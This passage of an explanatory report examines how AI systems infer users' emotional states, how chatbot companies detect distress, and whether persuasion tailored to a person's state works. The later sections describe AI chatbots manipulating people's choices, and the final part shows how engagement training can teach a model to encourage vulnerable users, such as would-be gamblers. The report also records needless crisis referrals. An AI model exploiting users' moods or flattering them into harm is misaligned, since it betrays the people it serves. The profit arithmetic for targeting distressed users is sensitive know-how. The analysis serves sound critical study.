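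Averaging several runs for each person would steady individual scores, but it takes more computing and cannot correct an error that every run repeats. A model that always mistakes politeness for contentment would be perfectly repeatable. Krzemińska and colleagues tested only repeatability and did not ask the callers how they felt.

Most of the measures that passed on single runs were simple, such as counts of words and turns. Overall valence came close, at 0.88 to 0.93 depending on the model. But the change in valence from one turn to the next was almost pure noise for the two Gemini models (0.05 and −0.03) and weak for GPT-4o (0.25). Subtracting one score from another removes whatever stayed the same and keeps the random error of both. A chatbot meant to notice when a user starts to feel worse depends on this comparison. Part of the problem may be that the models had to calculate the change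 themselves, so a developer might get steadier results by asking for two valence scores and subtracting them in ordinary code.

Updating or replacing the model can also change the scores. Of the 31 repeatable measures, only nine had nearly identical values for every pair of models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had excellent reliability on 126 measures, compared with 46 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But among the measures used for personalization, which were mostly scores for personality traits, it had excellent reliability on 4, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An operator that changes models during a long conversation could mistake a difference between the models for a change in the user.

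The study covers only 15 calls, and newer models may give more consistent scores. It also used speech, so it doesn't show how consistent the scores would be for typed messages, with or without keystroke timing.

### What a model represents without being asked

Both ExPerT and the call-centre study told a model to produce an estimate, which an operator can store and inspect. A model may also form something like an estimate while it processes an ordinary conversation. As it reads text, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, which determine the next word of its reply. Researchers can test whether activations contain information about the user by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them.

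Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each probe multiplies 5,120 activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Few real conversations are labeled with these traits, so the researchers generated thousands of conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits.

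On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 94 to 98% accurate. For these probes, the researchers added the beginning of a sentence about the user's trait to the conversation, which arguably prompted the model to consider that trait. But a second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, still reached 91 to 96%, so most of the information was present without the added text.

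These scores may partly reflect stereotypes in the generated conversations. With 19 real users, the probes for age, gender and education averaged 78% accuracy after six turns. But all 19 had a college degree, nearly all were under 35, and 11 were women. If none of them was over 64, always guessing "adult, female, college-educated" would have averaged 86%. The study therefore gives little evidence that the probes can tell a varied group of real users apart. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was also lower for women (59%) than for men (70%).

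Information in a model's activations doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions for each trait, whose answers might depend on that trait, and compared its replies after shifting the activations in the direction associated with it. When they shifted the activations towards opposite values of a trait, GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the values 93 to 100% of the time. For example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

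This study covered lasting traits, not passing states. Other researchers have found representations of emotion inside language models, but mostly of emotion in text. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that probes trained on emotions in artificial text also work well on real text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted activations between joy and anger. Three raters who didn't know the direction of the shift all recognized the intended change in the output. The output stayed fluent after shifts towards joy but was mostly garbled profanity after shifts towards anger.

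Anthropic has found similar representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude, according to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). These representations become active in appropriate situations, and strengthening them changes the model's behaviour.

None of these results shows that a model accurately represents what its user feels. A representation of anger could become active because the user is angry, because a character in the user's short story is angry, or because the model is about to write an angry line of dialogue. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the activations with users' own ratings of how they felt at the time.

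## Detecting distress in deployed chatbots

Several chatbot companies already run software that looks for signs of crisis in users' conversations. The basic case for it is that a chatbot cannot respond to a crisis it does not notice. Suppose a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. A parent who keeps medicine at home should get a direct answer, but someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die needs a different conversation. A chatbot that infers nothing about its users has to treat the two alike, so it will either deny the parent a useful answer or endanger the other person.

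A chatbot company already receives users' text, so it can look for signs of distress in it without collecting anything new. The important questions are how accurate the software is and what the company does when it is wrong.

### OpenAI's detectors

The first detailed figures came from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some users in more than one group.

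These small shares represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the company claimed over a billion by September. If the share is still 0.15%, that would be 1.5 million people a week out of a billion. But the estimate counts people whose conversations contain certain signs, which is not the same as counting people in crisis.

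Detection can change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its own standard became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a separate set of difficult cases, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The 65% estimate, which covers everyday use, presumably also leaves out bad replies in conversations the detector missed.

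*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults, one of two features OpenAI added in May 2026. The user names one person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

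The other feature lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations. A model trained for this writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them if a later request raises a serious concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, this feature and related training improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes about the user.

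For teenagers, the alerts go to a parent who has linked accounts with them, and since August 2026 they have covered eating disorders as well as self-harm. OpenAI also tries to estimate which users are under 18. It uses signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, the age of the account and their stated age, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media.

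### Anthropic and Inflection

Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai conversations. *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes it as a small AI model that scans the text for moments when someone might need support. It flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide. A banner then directs the user to a helpline or a chat with a trained person. When users mention that they are under 18, another classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account if the review confirms their age.

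Anthropic's published scores measure how Claude replies, and the company does not report how often the classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. In longer test conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had it take over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly, and it recovered in 91% of them.

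Inflection AI makes Pi, a chatbot that is more a companion than an office assistant. If the system detects content related to suicide or self-harm, Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local services, according to the company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*. Pi also interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide. Both companies use a directory of helplines from ThroughLine, which specializes in online crisis support.

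None of the three companies reports using keystroke timing to detect distress. They say they analyze text, and OpenAI says it also uses usage patterns to estimate age. This is consistent with the research so far, in which timing revealed little about people when the software had no baseline for their typing.

### Why most alarms may be false

OpenAI compares its base-rate problem to testing for a rare disease. The October post doesn't give the detector's error rates, so this calculation assumes a sensitivity of 90% (the detector flags 90% of people in crisis) and a specificity of 99% (it correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged). It uses a group of one million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are in a suicidal crisis.

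The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 users and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flags are correct.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because 13% of flags would then be right. Specificity makes much more difference:

| Specificity | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
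| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% |

The detector behind OpenAI's estimate may be closer to those in the lower rows of the table. A detector with 99% specificity would flag 1.1% of users, over seven times the published 0.15%. Either OpenAI's detector makes far fewer false alarms, or the company corrected for them. But a company can use one threshold for counting cases and a lower one, which produces more false alarms, for acting on them. OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

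Errors also accumulate over time. If the detector checked users weekly with a specificity of 99%, and its errors were independent, within a year it would have wrongly flagged 41% of the users who were never in crisis. In practice, the same people would probably trigger it repeatedly, such as crime writers, nurses and teenagers who type "kms" ("kill myself") about minor annoyances.

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and rejected 95% of the wrong ones, they would pass on 1,215 people in crisis and about 500 others. About 71% of the alerts would then be right, though the process would miss 285 people in crisis instead of 150. But with a billion users, the detector would produce 11.3 million flags a week, which would take about 23,600 full-time reviewers at five minutes per flag. A small team can handle Trusted Contact only because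 it is limited to people who have signed up, and perhaps because OpenAI sets a high threshold.

### Which responses tolerate mistakes

A detector can be good enough to prompt a gentle question even if only 12% of the people it flags are in crisis. "Are you safe right now?" takes a person who is fine a few seconds to answer. Seven or eight people would be asked unnecessarily for each person in crisis, which seems acceptable. The answer also provides new information, so the question works as a second test. A helpline banner is a similarly small interruption, which is why Anthropic can reasonably show one to novelists flagged by mistake. Switching to a more cautious model is more disruptive if it makes the chatbot refuse ordinary requests.

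An alert to another person reveals something private and can't be taken back. Trusted Contact reduces the harm by letting users choose the recipient in advance and by leaving the chat out of the alert. Alerting parents is riskier. One fictional user in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests was a suicidal 14-year-old who warned ChatGPT that contacting her abusive father would put her in danger. For a teenager like her, an accurate alert to a parent could do more harm than no alert.

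Calling the police requires the most accurate detection. In the example, officers would visit 9,985 people who were not in crisis to reach 1,350 who were. A visit can frighten or humiliate someone, or turn violent. People who heard about such visits might also stop telling chatbots how they feel, leaving the detector without the text it depends on. In its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its rules for teenagers, however, allow warnings to go to emergency services if necessary, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

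A company that raises its detection threshold to reduce false alarms will miss more people in distress, and some of them may die. OpenAI admitted in its 2025 post that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through content it should have blocked.

### Independent tests

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), conducted with a Stanford laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often handled a single clear message about mental health well but missed warning signs scattered through long conversations. Anthropic's own scores show the same gap between single messages and long conversations.

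The 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens tested parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played teenagers who explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between five minutes and an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Two other accounts, which the testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total. One of these was tested before the teen version launched, and psychiatrists judged 541 of its 990 prompts serious enough to warrant a referral to some source of help. Its two alerts came three hours and three days after the first such prompt.

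*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 based on Reuters, includes OpenAI's objection that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active. Linking accounts can take several hours to take effect. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than the three hours OpenAI specified, but others for longer. Even if OpenAI is right about most accounts, parents would hardly expect an undisclosed three-hour delay. OpenAI has since added the delay to its help pages.

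The institute's results don't establish its conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. The older accounts had also sent hundreds more prompts, so a detector with a small chance of reacting to each serious message would produce the same pattern. Either way, a teenager's first disclosure could easily go unnoticed.

ChatGPT's replies were better than its alerts, but uneven. Before and after the teen version launched, the testers sent 201 prompts that the psychiatrists thought deserved a referral. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and for depression it fell from 63% to 3%. The share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Updates to the underlying model may explain some of these changes, because the two rounds of testing were weeks apart.

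ChatGPT also gave crisis referrals in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. Each unnecessary referral does little harm, but teenagers who see them constantly may stop reading them.

Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to serious prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. ChatGPT had largely stopped asking questions, which is the response that works best when a detector makes mistakes. In another conversation, a tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

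Chatbot products sometimes failed to act on what the language model had detected about a user. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts typical of younger pupils, some of which gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the separate age-estimation system did not switch any of the accounts to the teen version within that week. ChatGPT also told one tester that it wouldn't contact parents, although that account had parental notifications turned on.

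These tests used actors following scripts, and the Youth AI Safety Institute did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. The institute states in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives some of its funding from makers of the technologies it evaluates but keeps full editorial control.

Among adults, Trusted Contact can only help those who have set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. It also said the feature did not yet work with voice. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, said members wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a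 suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never confided in anyone to sign up, because people who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden.

### Using the same estimate to sell

A company that can detect despair in order to help users could use the same estimate to sell them something or to keep lonely users talking. A detector too inaccurate to justify a call to the police could still be accurate enough for a company to exploit people, because showing an advert to the wrong person costs almost nothing. In the example, someone the detector has flagged is about 79 times as likely to be in crisis as a random user (12% against 0.15%), which would make the estimate very valuable to an advertiser.

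One reply is that a company can use signs of distress to protect users without also using them commercially. OpenAI describes its safety summaries as narrow in scope, kept for a limited time and not meant for general personalization. A company could go further by storing such summaries where its advertising and product teams cannot read them. This is better than giving up detection, which would leave people in crisis without help.

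But outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and even if access to the estimate is restricted, another model could process the same conversation and produce a new estimate for a different team. When the Youth AI Safety Institute created its teen accounts, the setting for personalized adverts was on by default, and these adverts can draw on "signals from your broader ChatGPT experience". OpenAI states on its help pages that teenagers don't see adverts, and the assessment found no evidence that distress estimates influence advertising for anyone.

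Complete separation would also have a drawback. Deep in a conversation in which a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for four days, ChatGPT asked which of two responses the user preferred. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into another conversation, about disordered eating. To prevent these interruptions, the software that requests feedback must at least receive a signal to hold off.

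## Whether persuasion works better when it fits a person's state

State-aware persuasion means choosing the content, tone or timing of a persuasive message based on an estimate of the person's current mental state. The estimate helps a persuader only if the software gets the state right, someone changes the message to fit it, and the changed message alters what the person believes or does more than an ordinary message would.

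The studies of typing and text tested the first link, and text did much better than timing. The second link used to be impractical, because no copywriter could write a different advert for every reader. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review, describes how language models help identify what a person is like and customize the message. Many studies have tested the third link, but nearly all of them fitted messages to lasting traits or to facts such as age and politics. Very few experiments have fitted messages to a passing mood.

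### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Fitting a message to someone's state can be considerate, as when a friend waits until you have slept before raising a difficult subject. Philosophers disagree about what turns such tact into manipulation. An example from *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) helps show where they differ. A nurse has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, poor sleep and money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate. She asks the chatbot whether to take them.

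Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. By their definition, the chatbot manipulates the nurse if it picks its argument because she is worn out and she doesn't know that's why. Telling her would then largely solve the problem. But a guilt trip can seem manipulative even when it is obvious to the victim.

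Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves regard as faulty, such as more fear about money than the nurse's debts justify. This account covers guilt trips, but it is harder to apply to a pitch that contains only true statements and arrives when she is too tired to weigh them.

Michael Klenk describes manipulators as careless, meaning that they choose whatever influence works without caring whether it helps the person see good reasons. This definition fits software that a company has tuned to increase sales, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Under it, much ordinary advertising may also count as manipulation.

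The choice between these accounts matters in practice because disclosure is a remedy under some of them but not others. None of them requires the manipulator to read the victim's mood cleverly, and crude manipulation can work. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral chatbot with two manipulative ones in conversations about financial and emotional choices. Both manipulative chatbots shifted people's preferences by almost the same amount, though only one had been given a set of psychological tactics.

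### Adverts fitted to personality

The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three Facebook campaigns run on more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes (the pages and topics they had endorsed) but not by personality, so the researchers inferred each person's personality from a single Like. In a database of personality questionnaires, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

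For a British beauty retailer, researchers wrote adverts for introverted and extraverted women and showed each kind to both groups. Women who saw an advert that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. Matched adverts led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with about 10 for mismatched adverts. Matching had no effect on clicks.

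Much of this advantage came from not showing introverts the extraverted advert. Introverts bought about twice as often after the introverted advert as after the extraverted one (16 against 8 per 100,000). Extraverts bought only slightly more often after the extraverted advert than after the introverted one (14 against 11), a difference that could be due to chance. A retailer who showed everyone the introverted advert would have kept most of the benefit.

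The second campaign advertised a crossword app. People low in openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention) installed it at a rate of 0.96% after the advert written for them and 0.41% after the other. People high in openness installed it at a rate of about 0.5% with either advert, but slightly more often with the low-openness one. On these figures, the company could have shown everybody the low-openness advert and got at least as many installs without profiling anyone.

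The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience already known to be introverted on average. A new advert, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", had an install rate of 0.37%, against 0.32% for the company's usual one. Matz and colleagues wrote the new advert for a trait, but it reads just as naturally as an appeal to a state, and the campaign can't show whether it worked on introverts or on tired people.

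Comparisons between adverts may also be unreliable, because advertising platforms try to show each advert to the users most likely to respond, so two adverts in the same test can reach different kinds of people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that differences in the results may not reflect the adverts' true effects.

Online experiments avoid this problem, though they usually measure opinions of adverts instead of purchases. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had early versions of ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities and political outlooks. Across studies totalling 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant. Most of these tests compared a matched message with a mismatched one, so the effects could come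 from the mismatched message putting people off.

The last study compared tailored adverts with generic ones. The researchers already had 297 participants' answers to a personality questionnaire, and ChatGPT wrote adverts tailored to each person's most extreme trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both adverts, the difference was $58. For sneakers, the increases were small and not statistically significant. Participants didn't have to spend any money. In a preregistered study from the same paper, tailoring made people rate messages as more effective but didn't reliably raise what they said they would pay.

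Later studies also mostly found that people prefer messages written for their personality. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* found the effect in 16 of 18 conditions, with standardized differences (d) of 0.27 to 0.68. At a d of 0.68, a program could correctly guess from someone's preference whether they were high or low in the trait about 63% of the time, by the same calculation as for hold times. So even with the largest effect, many people would prefer the message that wasn't written for their personality.

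Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to protect them. In one study by Matz and colleagues, the effect of tailoring persisted when participants knew that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports the same for warnings about political adverts matched to openness. If that holds more widely, disclosure might reveal an influence without weakening it.

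### Debates and political conversations

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can respond to objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They also instructed GPT-4 to use this information to persuade.

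With the personal details, GPT-4's odds of producing stronger agreement with its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by language models, took an early version of this result to suggest that personalization was crucial.

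That doesn't follow, because one result can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is within the range of chance. The right test directly compares GPT-4 when it had the details with GPT-4 when it didn't. The original paper gave P = 0.04 for this comparison, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The correction puts the estimated advantage from the details at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07), so the details may have helped a great deal or not at all.

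Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested whether personalization makes language models better at changing political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such personal data, or trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

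Conversations without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a chatbot that makes many dubious claims may be a greater risk to users than one that knows personal details about them.

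However, the comparison probably understates how much adaptation contributes. Even a model without personal data could read and respond to what the user typed, including a statement that they were frightened. Conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and some of that gain may come from adapting to the person's replies. The experiments measure the effect of giving the model extra data about a person, which is narrower than the effect of responding to them.

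*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, argues that it is more useful to ask which kinds of personalization work, and by how much, than whether personalization works at all, because a persuader who can personalize can always choose not to. That is true of an ideal persuader, but a real one can misjudge the person and send a message that works less well than a generic one.

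### Messages fitted to a passing state

The most direct recent test used bodily signals, not typing. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn, along with the resting averages for both. It was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations, and participants didn't learn about the sensing until halfway through the study.

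Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, the shift towards the chatbot's position was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

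These effects are large for such a weak signal, which is a reason for caution. The researchers switched on the data and the instructions together, so the instructions may have caused much of the effect. In a preliminary test, judges recognized emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 cases when the model had both, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. The data evidently changed what the model wrote, but that could happen even if the data didn't accurately reflect anyone's feelings, and another person's heart rate might have had the same effect.

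A simpler explanation may be that participants found firm statements more persuasive than repeated questions. In the logs, 92% of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark without sensing, compared with 68% with sensing. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the instructions the same and give the model someone else's signals.

After participants were told about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Their opinions did not change comparably. Since the announcement always came halfway through, fatigue or practice could explain the drop. One participant who knew about the signals still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

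An older experiment asked people how they felt instead of inferring it. *MindShift* (2023) describes a phone app for students and young professionals who wanted to use their phones less. When they opened a distracting app out of habit, they reported whether they were stressed, bored or neither, and GPT-3.5 wrote a message to persuade them to stop. Over five weeks, 25 people tried both this version and a simpler one.

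Participants quit the distracting app after 20.1% of the messages fitted to their state and 12.0% of the simpler ones, but the difference over whole visits to distracting apps (45.1% against 38.5%) was not statistically significant. The simpler version also lacked the persuasion strategies that the full version matched to each state, so the fitted messages may have worked better because of the strategies themselves rather than the matching.

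Health researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive interventions" for support that an app offers when it detects a particular state. Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, consider the idea promising but the evidence limited.

Emotions can also correlate with a decision without giving a persuader a way to change it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied how chatbots asked for charitable donations. People who felt better or more aroused gave more, and pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse, but none of the chatbots' styles significantly changed how much people gave. Generous people may feel more moved when someone describes a good cause.

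There are signs that persuasion works better when a message fits a person's state, but they come from very small studies that changed several things at once and didn't use typing.

### Advertisers' interest in moods

Companies already promote mood targeting without waiting for this evidence. In *Amplifying Ad Campaign Success with Mood Targeting*, AdsWizz offers advertisers segments of music listeners such as "Angsty", "Chill" and "Happy". An advertising executive told Digiday that mood is a better basis for choosing an audience than demographics or past behaviour. Both have a commercial interest, and neither offers a test of whether mood-matched adverts work better.

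The most notorious case is a Facebook document that The Australian newspaper reported in May 2017. Two executives in Facebook's Australian office had prepared it for an advertiser. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could tell from posts and photos when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when young people needed a boost in confidence.

Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people expressed themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target adverts. It admitted that the work had not gone through its usual research review. In 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low, such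 as when a girl deleted a selfie. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was false. If her account is true, it shows that the company tried to use teenagers' moods, but not that this made the adverts work better.

Chatbots give advertisers far more information about people than photos do. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and adverts to show them on its platforms, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose adverts.

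OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the adverts, keep them separate from answers and deny advertisers access to chats. It also ruled out adverts near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

These exclusions are based on topic, but people can reveal their mental state while discussing any topic. Someone who asks for a cheap dinner for one after a breakup hasn't mentioned health, religion or politics, but has revealed a lot about how they may be feeling. The exclusions also depend on software recognizing sensitive conversations, and it will miss some, just as distress detectors do.

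Separating adverts from answers helps protect users, because a recommendation inside an answer is harder to recognize as advertising. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which chatbots elicited personal information from users and then included sponsored content in their replies to them. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the chatbot had influenced them when it included adverts than when it didn't. People who didn't notice the influence couldn't report it, so the true effect may be larger.

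### Why a weak detector can still pay

A persuader can benefit from targeting people even if it misjudges most of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 users and a pitch designed for people in a certain state, such as loneliness. All the numbers are assumptions. The state makes 10% of users susceptible, and the fitted pitch raises their chance of buying by 5 percentage points compared with the ordinary pitch. It lowers everyone else's chance by 1 point. The company's detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, so it flags 60% of the susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

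| | Pitch to everyone | Pitch to flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users reached | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Sales gained among them | 500 | 300 |
| Other users reached | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Sales lost among them | 900 | 180 |
| Net change in sales | −400 | +120 |

Only a quarter of the users the detector flags are susceptible, but using it still turns a loss of 400 sales into a gain of 120.

In general, let p be the share of users who are susceptible, g the gain among them and l the loss among everyone else. The fitted pitch pays among flagged users if

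sensitivity / (1 − specificity) > (1 − p) × l / (p × g)

The left side is the detector's chance of flagging a susceptible user divided by its chance of flagging any other user. Here it is 0.6/0.2, or 3, and the right side is (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 5), or 1.8. If the right side is below 1, the pitch is profitable even when the company sends it to everyone. Using the detector could then lower the profit, because it misses some susceptible users.

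Only some of the detectors in earlier sections would pass this test. The phone variable flagged 44% of people whose pain got worse and 39% of the rest, a ratio of 1.1, so a company using it would lose money. The language model applied to personal diaries flagged 93% of depressed cases and about 24% of the others, a ratio of 3.9. But a detector that is good at finding depression may be poor at finding susceptibility to a particular pitch.

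The loss among other users is the least certain of the assumptions, though there is some evidence that a pitch can backfire. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analysed 1,017 conversations about donating to charity. People donated in 56% of the conversations without an appeal to guilt, 46% of those with an early appeal and 16% of those with a late one. But persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing, especially late in a conversation, and that would produce the same pattern.

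The size of the gain matters even more. If the fitted pitch raised susceptible users' chance of buying by only half a percentage point, the same detector would lose the company 150 sales, and it would need a ratio above 18 to break even. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similarly small average gain from personalization, though they measured opinions on a 100-point scale rather than purchases.

A company can find out which case it is in by comparing sales, without checking whether its estimates of people's feelings are correct. In the original example, the fitted pitch raises sales among flagged users by an average of half a percentage point. If 5% of them would buy anyway, a trial would need about 31,000 flagged users in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This company doesn't have that many, but a company whose chatbot has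 a billion users could recruit them in an afternoon.

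## How training for engagement can exploit users' states

A company can end up exploiting lonely or desperate users without designing a pitch for them. Many companies train or tune their products to increase use, return visits or approval ratings, a practice called engagement optimization. If a chatbot earns more approval by treating vulnerable people differently, training can teach it to do so, even if nobody programmed it to detect vulnerability.

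### How the behaviour can arise

Developers often use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signal can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so the model can learn to use one kind of reply after cues where it scores well and avoid it after cues where it scores badly.

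Suppose users tell a chatbot that they are tempted to gamble with their rent money. Most would rate a warning 8 out of 10 and encouragement 3. But 2% badly want permission, and would rate a warning 5 and encouragement 9.

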